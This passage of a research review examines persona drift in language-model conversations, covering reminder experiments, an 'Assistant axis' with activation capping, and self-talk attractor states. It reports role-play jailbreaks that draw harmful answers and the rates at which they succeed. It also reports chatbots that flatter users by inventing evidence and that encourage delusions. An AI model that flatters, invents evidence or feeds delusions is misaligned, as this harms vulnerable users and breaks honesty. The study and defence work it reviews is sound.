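where g is the systematic change, η is noise no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g is a straight line, a + bD, this is the linear model with φ = 1 + b. Without reminders, its long-run level D* is −a/b. A negative b is the "restoring force", or pull toward that level.

From this, Dongre and colleagues derive the bound

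|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and plays the role of φ, and δ̄ is the average strength of reminders. They say that reminders can lower the level when δ̄ exceeds ε, but in that case the bound is false. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1, δ̄ = 2 and a starting deviation of 4, it states at t = 0 that 4 is at most 2. As t grows, the right-hand side becomes negative, which no absolute value can be.

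The mistake is easy to correct. A reminder of strength δ at every turn lowers the long-run level by δ/(1 − λ), and noise moves D at most ε/(1 − λ) from this new level. Reminders can therefore help even when they are weaker than the noise. The theory also predicts that a single reminder's effect shrinks to λ times its previous size each turn, which an experiment could test.

### Two experiments with reminders

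In the first experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules: three bullet points, an academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Each new message conflicted more with those rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6.

The second used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The test model played a customer with a fixed goal and received reminders of it at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fit the customer's profile and goal.

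| Model | KL divergence, without → with reminders | Change | Judge's score, without → with reminders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 → 3.30 | +16% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 → 3.38 | +18% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 → 3.42 | +27% |

The judge's scores improved by more than the divergence did. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate its immediate effect. However, the replies became slightly less similar in meaning to GPT-4.1's for two models and slightly more similar for the third.

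Another table in the same paper lists the divergence for LLaMA 3.1 8B as 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, a 31% reduction. These figures do not match the ones above, and the text cites reductions of up to 30% without explaining the discrepancy between the two sets.

### The same numbers from noise

To show that a restoring force exists, Dongre and colleagues regress the change in divergence on its current value, using the kind of linear fit described at the end of the previous section. They interpret the negative slopes as evidence of this force.

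But plain noise also gives a negative slope. Suppose each turn's divergence is an independent draw with variance V. The change from one turn to the next then has variance 2V, and its covariance with the current value is −V. Regressing the change on the current value therefore gives a slope of −V/V = −1, a correlation of −V/√(V × 2V) = −0.71, and an R², the share of variance that the line explains, of 0.5. Similarly, the die roll after a six can't be higher and is usually lower, even though the rolls are independent.

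Here are the six fits that Dongre and colleagues report, with φ worked out from the slope.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | φ = 1 + b | R² | Rank correlation | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | – | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.494 | −0.321 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.626 | −0.893 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.494 | −0.750 | 14.8 |
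| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.278 | −0.536 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.723 | −0.893 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 0.538 | −0.821 | 17.6 |

The GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B runs without reminders are almost exactly what independent noise would give. A restoring-force model could describe such noise if the force fully corrected each deviation within a single turn. A high divergence at one turn would then not help predict the divergence at the next, and there would be no accumulated drift to reverse.

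Dongre and colleagues take the R² values as a sign that the linear model captures much of the variation. But for a long series from a stable linear model, R² is (1 − φ)/2. A slow but real pull, with φ = 0.8, would give an R² of only 0.1, so high values here point away from gradual return.

The GPT-4.1 rows are nearly a control because they compare the model with itself. A model's divergence from itself on the same input is zero, so if both copies received the same text, the estimated level of 1.8 must be measurement error. Elsewhere, the paper reports this self-divergence as below 0.05 and, in a plot, as about 0.7. Yet the estimated "restoring force" is as strong for GPT-4.1 as for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

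The slope of −2.444 implies an unstable process. With φ = −1.44, a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 at the next turn, then 2.09, then −3.01. The process would move away from the calculated level of 17.6 rather than settle there. Their bound requires φ to lie between 0 and 1, and only one of the six fits meets that condition.

Each of these fits appears to rest on only seven data points, which is the number of changes in an eight-turn conversation. All six reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/28, as any rank correlation computed from seven points without ties must be. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, the standard 95% confidence interval for a slope fitted to seven such points is roughly −2.3 to 0.2, which includes both instability and no pull at all.

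Dongre and colleagues report that the slopes stay negative when they resample the conversations. That doesn't rule out noise or a random walk, in which a quantity wanders without any resting point. Short stretches of a random walk also tend to give negative slopes, because only lower values can follow the highest value in a short record.

The estimated levels don't all support the claim that reminders lower the equilibrium. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the level rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. The paper also treats the flattening of a running average as convergence, but a running average of noise flattens too.

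The results are still evidence against rapid growth in divergence during short conversations, since none appeared over the turns measured. Reminders also helped somewhat on τ-bench. But the regressions are not evidence that a force was returning the models to an equilibrium.

### Longer conversations

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* used longer conversations and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them from the student. Four models rated the symptoms every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54.

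Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The fitted decline after the second reading was 2.4 points per reading, which leaves about 8 points for the first interval. If the rating had been approaching a level at a constant φ, with the same first drop and the same total fall, the five remaining drops would have been about 5.0, 3.1, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. The researchers did not fit that curve, but the best of the five they tried declined at a constant rate after the second reading. The rating was still falling at turn 28.

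It couldn't keep falling at that rate, because it would reach zero in about 13 more turns. A longer experiment would therefore show drift levelling off, but perhaps only because the student had no symptoms left. The sarcastic and cold personas in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* drifted toward the models' defaults, which also suggests that drift can level off because the model has returned to its default and no longer follows the persona instruction.

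Reminders slowed the students' decline but didn't stop it. A two-sentence reminder cut the later rate of decline by 22–27%, and repeating the whole persona cut it by 35–38%. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the average rating changed by less than a point over intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points over intervals without one, though the intervals without one include the steep early drop. The effect of a reminder seems to be temporary, so the fixed schedules look better than they should, because their final rating came just after a reminder.

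The best results came from a separate model that compared the student's latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a specific correction whenever they differed by more than about four points. This cut the rate of decline by 87%. The corrections act as a restoring force, but one that the experimenters added. The correcting model also used the same questionnaire that the researchers used to measure success, which may exaggerate the improvement.

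More frequent reminders may help further. *DIAL* (2026) proposes a method for steering models. In its ten-turn test, combining steering with repeating the instruction in every user message preserved the requested trait best. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested repeated instructions and other remedies. They improved compliance by up to 79%, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*.

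Researchers would need much longer series to detect a restoring force within the model itself. When the true φ is zero, the standard error of its estimate is about 1/√n after n turns. That is 0.38 for seven turns and 0.1 for a hundred, so a hundred turns would usually be enough to tell a φ of 0.3 from noise. The score would also have to stay well away from the ends of its scale.

A more direct test would start with pairs of conversations identical up to, say, turn 40. One conversation in each pair would then get a reminder visible for a single reply. If φ is 0.8 and the reminder opens an average gap of 4 points, the gap should shrink to 3.2 at the next turn and 2.6 at the one after. The gap should disappear by the next turn under independent noise and persist under a random walk.

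The researchers would also need to test the opposite change by telling the model to drop its role for one reply. Behaviour can slip back after a reminder under either a fading instruction or a restoring force, but only a restoring force should bring the role back after a lapse. If conversations return to the same level after both reminders and lapses, the φ estimated from one set of pairs should predict how quickly the next set returns.

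## Persona drift driven by what the user says

In most conversations, nobody gives the model a role to play, so it starts in its default character, a helpful assistant. The user is then the main outside influence on it. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far different kinds of user move three open models from that default: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### A scale for the default character

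The researchers began with 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per character, which gave 1,200 answers for each. A second model filtered out answers that were out of character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers, at a layer in the middle of the network, so that each character had its own vector (a long list of numbers). They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference:

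v = average as the default Assistant − average over the characters.

A reply's score is the projection of its average activation onto v. A high score means the network's state is close to its usual state as the Assistant.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from figures like bards and ghosts to figures like reviewers and consultants. It was similar to v, though the angle between them was up to about 45 degrees at the middle layer. The default Assistant lay almost at one end of this direction but in the middle of every other direction they checked. Pushing activations toward the Assistant end of the axis made the models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that use a role to obtain them. Pushing the other way made the models more likely to claim another identity, such as an economist born in São Paulo.

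A single score still leaves out a lot about a persona. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction and uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming it is the only correct Assistant direction.

### Coding, writing, therapy and philosophy

Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users. They asked for help with coding or writing, talked through emotional problems as if with a therapist, or discussed the nature of AI. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, covering 20 topics for each of five invented users. The tested model had no system prompt.

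In coding and writing conversations, scores generally fell slightly but stayed in the Assistant's normal range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they fell much further across all three models and all three simulated users. Llama drifted most in philosophy. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because users asked for particular literary voices.

The average curves can be misleading because each point includes only the conversations that lasted that long. If calmer conversations tend to end early, the average falls even though no conversation has changed. The simulated users also had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior", so the results don't show how often real conversations drift.

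### How much the latest message decides

The researchers sorted user messages by the scores of the replies that followed. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests for edits kept scores high. Scores were low after users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific authorial voice, or pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its experiences.

They then tried to predict scores from an embedding of the latest message alone. The embedding explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's score, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply's score. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

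If they are right, the model is a driven system with a short memory. Let m(t) be the score that the message at turn t would produce on its own. Then

x(t) = φx(t−1) + (1 − φ)m(t) + noise,

with φ close to 0. A steady decline in x would mean that the user's messages had steadily changed, perhaps from a complaint about work to a confession. A question about Python would bring the model straight back.

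φ cannot be estimated from the slope of the decline. If m falls by the same amount every turn, x eventually falls by that amount every turn too, whatever the value of φ. A larger φ only makes x lag further behind m. The lag is φ/(1 − φ) turns, which is one turn when φ is 0.5 and four turns when φ is 0.8.

The regressions don't show that φ is small either. Suppose that φ is 0, the message explains 65% of the variance in position, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The message then explains 10% of the variance in the change, as observed. But suppose instead that half the conversations have scores centred on 1 and the other half on −1, with a variance of 0.5 around each centre. If the only relevant information in a message is which half it belongs to, it explains 67% of the variance in position and none of the variance in the change, for any φ, including one close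 to 1. The four domains differ a lot in their average scores, and a message about a software bug clearly belongs to the coding domain, so differences between domains could account for much of the result.

Adding the previous score to the regression would help to separate the two explanations, especially if the researchers did so within each domain.

One case study suggests that the score depends partly on earlier turns. A user told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and its score dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations then raised the score over several turns until it was back in the Assistant's range. At that point, Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. The researchers take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", but the user was asking the kind of question that produces high scores anyway. Evidence for an attractor would be a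 return to the default under messages that push the score in neither direction.

### The same question after different histories

A cleaner way to test for memory is to hold the latest message fixed and vary the earlier ones. In another experiment, *The Assistant Axis* opened conversations with requests to play various roles and followed each with the same set of 440 harmful questions. The first reply's score correlated with the rate of harmful answers at the second turn (0.39 to 0.52). The role request was still in the transcript, so the earlier text evidently affected the later answers.

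Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did something similar with real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. They then deleted the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. A judge rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, they asked the same model the question after meaningless filler text of equal length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

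In a session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after filler. Coding had looked like the safest domain in *The Assistant Axis*, which scored replies about the code itself. A model can evidently seem stable while coding and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

The gap was often present at the first measurement and did not keep growing. This does not show that drift levels off. The contexts were about 30,000 characters long and the full session had 9,643 steps, so most snapshots apparently contained only part of it. If each snapshot holds a similar amount of text, the gap would stay roughly level even for a model whose drift grows with everything it reads. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions also moved the answers by a similar amount, which suggests that the kind of text in the context matters more than the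 sequence of events in the session.

Recent text still has a strong influence. A short inserted exchange that restated the assistant's style restored the default in nearly all the models tested. Tests with placebo exchanges suggest that part of the effect may come from any interruption to the conversation.

### Assigned characters over 102 rounds

Users can also gradually weaken a character that the system prompt assigns. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of 102 rounds. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or sent ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

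The user's messages came from a fixed list, so they didn't respond to anything the model wrote. The researchers ran each dialogue twice with the messages in different orders, so a steady change in their content is an unlikely cause of drift. They also cut the dialogues at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

A judge rated the replies for knowledge, style and staying in character. With ordinary requests, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the ratings were significantly lower only in the final rounds. The content of the messages therefore strongly affected how fast the model drifted out of character, even without escalation.

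This fits the results on the default character. Practical requests keep an ordinary chatbot in character and pull a model playing HAL 9000 out of character, because they push the model toward the Assistant. A model's answers to a personality test also moved away from its assigned character and toward the answers the same model gives with no character assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* left out personas of students with mild ADHD symptoms because they show negligible drift, presumably since they start so close to the default.

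Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not estimate a final level for the curves. In the interviews, a significant decline appeared late, which suggests that the curves had not levelled off by round 102. With ordinary requests, the curves dropped early and did not recover, which fits either levelling off or continued decline.

They also counted word patterns that distinguish a model in character from the same model without a character, and found 41% fewer after the full dialogue than with no dialogue at all. This doesn't settle the question either, because the count could have been shrinking toward zero at a constant rate, with a half-life of about 133 rounds, or it could have dropped by 41% in the first 20 rounds and then stayed there. The larger models held their characters better, but their decline was still significant.

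### Putting a floor under the score

*The Assistant Axis* also tested a way to prevent drift, called *activation capping*. Let h be the network's activation at some layer, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ a threshold. The program replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. With τ = 5, an activation that projects to 8 is left alone, while one that projects to 3 has 2v added to it, which brings it up to 5. Despite its name, the cap is a floor.

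The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of scores across their collection of role-played and ordinary answers, which is close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers. These prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so about a quarter to a third would still work.

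Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. But the researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the chosen combination would probably do a little worse on new tests. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play, where a cap that holds a model near the Assistant persona seems most likely to do harm.

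The cap differs from the restoring force in the previous section because it doesn't depend on the model's history. It immediately raises an activation below the threshold to the threshold, and doesn't change one just above it. A user could still keep the model's activation at the threshold for an entire conversation.

The researchers also replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. In one, the user's family was worried, and the uncapped Qwen had called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, it hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. But the replay reused messages the user had written in reply to the uncapped model. A user who received the milder answers might have calmed down or pushed harder.

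### When the user moves too

When the user also responds to the model, the pair can be less stable than either alone. Suppose each keeps 80% of its own deviation from one turn to the next and picks up 10% of the other's. A shared deviation then shrinks by only 10% per turn, so its half-life is 6.6 turns, compared with 3.1 for either alone. If each picks up 20%, a shared deviation never fades, and above 20% it grows.

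Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of such a pair. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. It is true, but she starts at 50%. In each round:

1. She states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
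3. With probability π, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot never flatters.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. With no flattery (π = 0), almost none did. The share was significantly higher even at π = 0.1 and reached half at π = 1.

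The mechanism is easy to work out. Each report multiplies or divides the odds of the truth by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so 99% confidence in the falsehood takes 12 more false reports than true ones. If p is her belief in the truth, the next report favours the truth with probability

0.6(1 − π) + πp.

She tends to move toward the truth when this is above one half and away from it when this is below. The balance point is p = 0.6 − 0.1/π. At π = 0.8 it is 0.475, just below her starting belief, so a little bad luck early on can push her below the balance point. It separates two basins, one leading to certainty in the truth and the other to certainty in the falsehood.

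When π is below one sixth, the balance point would be negative, so the reports favour the truth whatever she believes. The extra users who reached 99% at π = 0.1 would therefore tend to recover if they kept talking. A count of everyone who ever reaches 99% includes these temporary errors as well as lasting ones.

Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, the chatbot could choose which evidence to report but could not invent any. This reduced the number of spirals without eliminating them. By the same calculation as above, a basin around the falsehood now exists only if π exceeds 5/12, or about 0.42. They cite measurements that put flattery by leading models at 50% to 70%, which would be high enough for the basin to exist.

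In the second, the user knew that the chatbot might flatter her and estimated how often it did. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she tended to notice the flattery and discount what the chatbot told her. With both remedies together, flattery still raised the rate of spirals when π was 0.2 or higher, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery than invented ones.

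### What the chat logs show

The simulations show that flattery could produce spirals even if the user is fully rational, but they contain no human data. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a different two-way model to 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. They found the participants through contacts in the media and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labeled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

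In their model, each such message raises the log-odds that later messages will also endorse a delusion, and this effect fades exponentially. The table gives their estimates, with the retention factor calculated from the half-life. Only the turns of the speaker being influenced are counted.

| Influence | Momentary strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Retention factor | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
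|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.76 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The user's latest message strongly affects the chatbot, but that effect is mostly gone a turn later, much as *The Assistant Axis* suggests. The effects of the chatbot's own earlier messages last longer and add up. At a retention factor of 0.76, an unbroken run of delusional messages builds up to about four times the effect of one.

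Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit significantly worse. This supports the two-way account, but a shared topic could produce the same pattern. If a conversation turns to a secret theory of physics for 30 messages, both speakers will endorse it for a while even if neither influences the other. The program that labelled each message also saw the three before it, so its errors could easily carry over from one message to the next and look like influence. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not causal and comes from an unusual group of users.

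The logs also raise doubts about two assumptions in the simulations. The simulated chatbot's replies don't depend on its own earlier replies, which were the largest influence in the logs, and the simulated user never forgets. If her log-odds kept only 75% of their value each turn, as the users' own influence did in the logs, even an endless run of false reports would leave her no more than 84% sure of the falsehood. The 84% figure is only an illustration, because what people write is an imperfect guide to what they believe, but it shows how much the spiral depends on the user's perfect memory.

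An experiment that made people delusional would be unethical, but researchers could test how a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones without new participants. They could take donated transcripts, replace the chatbot's delusional replies with non-delusional ones, leave the user's messages unchanged, and have the same model write the next reply. If the estimates in the table are causal, replacing a reply from one turn back should have nearly twice the effect of replacing one from three or four turns back.

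## What a model converges on when it talks to itself

In the chat logs, the largest influence on a chatbot's messages was its own earlier messages. Self-play removes the user, so only those earlier messages, the opening instruction and the software that passes messages back and forth still shape the conversation.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave the two copies prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Most conversations then moved through profuse thanks to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages of blank space. Anthropic named this ending "spiritual bliss" and reports that it emerged without intentional training.

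The evidence includes word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, or about three times a turn. "Eternal" appeared in all but one. The theme was nearly universal, but the counts don't show when it arose. Some of the averages are also misleading. The spiral emoji averaged 15 per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total, so the other 199 averaged fewer than two.

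In the interview *Claude Finds God*, two of the researchers, Bowman and Fish, describe observations that suggest this ending has a wide basin of attraction. Bowman calls it the default outcome, although a prompt can steer the models elsewhere. Models told only to discuss some subject reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move on to bliss. Bowman also wrote prompts meant to produce the dark prophecies found in other AI-to-AI conversations online, but got almost none.

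Even in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One of these conversations began with Claude planning a network of darknet nodes for an auditor who was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

The remaining 87% of conversations had not entered the state by turn 50. If the chance of entering it were the same at every turn, half the conversations would have done so after about 250 turns, but nobody has shown that the chance is constant or that the rest would ever enter the state. The other speaker was an automated auditor, so the 13% is weak evidence about conversations with people.

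### No way to end

Anthropic also ran a version in which either copy could end the conversation at any time. The copies did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other as usual, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence.

In the main experiment, the software kept requesting replies whether or not anything was left to discuss. Much of what Anthropic found at turn 30 may therefore be what Claude writes after a conversation is over. The attractor would still be real, but it would be a property of conversations that the copies can't end. To test this, researchers could let the copies signal that the conversation is finished, continue it anyway, and check whether the spiritual phase usually begins before or after the signal.

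Anthropic's April 2026 card describes a later experiment without a second copy, in which a user repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview the word "hi". For about seven turns, the model commented on the repetition. It then settled on a format, such as a serial story, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. In one story, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi".

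The user's messages contained no new material, so the build-up and the collapse must have come from the model and its own earlier replies. Evidently, both can happen without two copies of the model reinforcing each other.

### How the endings changed

The April 2026 card compares several Claude models under the same conditions, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The table shows the most common topics and endings that Anthropic reports in its text. A dash means that Anthropic gives no figure there.

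| Model | Topic | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

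No model from the 4.5 generation onward reached the bliss ending in any of its 200 conversations. Each model's true rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 1.5%, so sampling error does not explain the fall from 32%.

In one conversation between two copies of Mythos Preview, the copies wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised that the other's next symbol would be the last word. The other thanked it and agreed that this was the last word, and the first replied with a turtle emoji. Their writing was still coherent, but they couldn't end the conversation because each kept answering the other's farewells.

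Anthropic's newer *System Card* reports, for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), list no section on self-interaction, so it is unclear whether those models still get stuck exchanging goodbyes.

### Why the figures from different cards don't line up

The 90–100% from 2025 and the 2026 figures measure different things, so the lower 2026 figures don't show that Claude has largely stopped discussing consciousness. In 2025, Anthropic counted every conversation that explored consciousness, self-awareness or the models' own experience. In 2026, it reported the dominant topic of each conversation. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary with values read off the 2026 charts, puts consciousness at about 35% for Opus 4, the same model that scored 90–100% a year earlier. The prompts also changed, to variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context",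 but the change in counting probably explains more of the difference.

Topic labels cause a similar problem within the 2026 card. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations. But the model typically opens by asking the other copy what its experience is like, and the "uncertainty" that dominates half its conversations is mostly about that experience. The 2025 definition would have included these conversations.

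The same difficulty applies to how conversations end. The 2025 description groups spiritual language with emoji and silence, whereas the 2026 card has separate categories for bliss, emoji exchanges and blank space. A conversation that discussed cosmic unity and ended with a single folded-hands emoji might count as bliss in the 2025 card and as an emoji exchange in the 2026 card.

Some of the change is clearly real, though. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The older models tended to use sparkles, stars and infinity signs, while Opus 4.6 tended to use waving hands and thumbs-up, which suggest a goodbye more than a revelation.

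A more basic limitation is that every conversation stopped at turn 30. Bowman describes longer runs with Opus 4 in which the manic phase gave way to calm, and then to many turns that were empty except for an occasional candle emoji. Two models could follow the same path at different speeds and receive different labels at turn 30, because one was still in the manic phase and the other had already gone quiet.

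### Other developers' models

An informal survey from early 2026 applied a similar procedure to models from several developers. It used five open-ended prompts and 30-turn conversations, and each model was told that it was a helpful assistant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and protocols, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast produced long strings of invented cosmic words.

GPT-5.2 was hard to divert. When the prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, the copies began normally but ended in a loop. When the instructions forbade the model's usual system-building, a branching decision procedure still appeared by turn 22. When the prompt included both the climbing topic and the prohibition, the copies kept to climbing but soon began analysing chains of failure as if they were debugging software.

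The most informative results come from Olmo, an open model whose developers publish versions saved during training. An early version repeated bullet points about safety policy. In a later version, all five conversations settled into exact two-message cycles, much like the paraphrase chains. After a further stage of training, the conversations became varied again, and late in reinforcement learning four of the five turned meditative. Bowman points out that comparisons between released Claude models are far from controlled experiments because the models differ in so many ways. The Olmo versions share much more of their training history, so they are better evidence that later training can create an ending and remove it again, although five conversations per version is a very small sample.

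The released Olmo models had no single characteristic topic, but some of their conversations became farewell loops, in which the models reworded the same goodbye at every turn. Claude models do this too. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blog post about conversations that began with "Hello there", describes models that kept saying goodbye to each other.

A conversation can end strangely without having reached an attractor. In one conversation from the survey, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed near the end to have been a human all along. A commenter noticed that the message began with a marker that opens the user's turn, which suggests a formatting slip. The other copy replied with a question, so the conversation would have continued without the turn limit. The survey's author had seen this ending only once, so nothing suggests that it recurs or lasts.

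### A small bias, amplified

The most popular explanation for the bliss ending comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He starts with an image generator that was asked to reproduce its own output hundreds of times. The people in the picture gradually turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suggests that the generator had a bias toward adding diversity that was too slight to see in a single image but accumulated with each copy.

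On his account, Claude also has a slight bias. Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". It still answers a question about flatworm genetics normally. But when two copies have nothing else to discuss, each picks up the other's slight spirituality and adds a little more.

How far can a small bias go in 30 turns? Let x be a score for spiritual content, from 0 for an ordinary conversation to 1 for full bliss, and let

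x(t+1) = g·x(t) + b.

This is the linear model from the first section without the noise. The *gain* g is the retention factor, except that it may now exceed 1, and b is the bias that each turn adds. Starting from x = 0, the score after t turns is

x(t) = b(1 − g^t)/(1 − g),

and it stays at 1 once it gets there.

| Gain g | Bias b | Where it is heading | After 7 turns | After 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
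| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 1.05 | 0.01 | Top of the scale | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 1.10 | 0.01 | Top of the scale | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

With a bias of 0.01 and a gain of 0.95, the score levels off at 0.2, so repetition alone does not turn a slight tendency into an extreme one. With a gain of 0.99, the score approaches 1.0, but it covers only about a quarter of the distance in 30 turns and needs about 300 to cover 95%. That pace fits an image chain with hundreds of rounds but is too slow for Opus 4, which had usually converged by turn 30. Converging that quickly requires a larger bias or a gain above one.

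A larger bias moves the score most in the first few turns and less and less afterwards, while a gain above one makes it move slowly at first and then faster. At turn 7, the four rows with the smaller bias are almost indistinguishable, so researchers would have to score the whole conversation to estimate the gain.

A gain above one also amplifies random variation. With g = 1.1 and b = 0.01, the balance point is x = −0.1, slightly on the dry and technical side. Conversations that fall below it grow steadily more dry and technical. If chance moves the score by about 0.05 a turn, this would happen to roughly 18% of conversations. Anthropic reports no other comparable state in Opus 4, which counts against a strong gain with a tiny bias unless the random variation is very small.

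The opening messages suggest that the bias is not tiny. In the two free conversations that Anthropic prints in the 2025 card, the first message already proposes talking about what it is like to be an AI. A bias that is negligible in a conversation about flatworms can be large when there is no task, and feedback then needs to amplify it less. That makes Alexander's explanation less surprising, but it also accounts for less because it has to assume a sizeable bias.

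Fish isn't surprised by the amplification, but he is surprised that this particular tendency dominates almost every time, when Claude has many others. He suggests that it is perhaps slightly stronger than the rest. That may be right, but nobody predicted this by measuring Claude's tendencies beforehand.

### Why it winds down

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, raised an objection that neither researcher fully answered. If each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it goes quiet instead. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation fails, since someone extrapolating from the philosophical stage could just as well have predicted ever deeper philosophy.

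The objection rules out the one-score model. With a positive gain and a constant bias, a score that starts at 0 can rise or level off but can't rise and then fall. For it to do that, a second quantity must also change.

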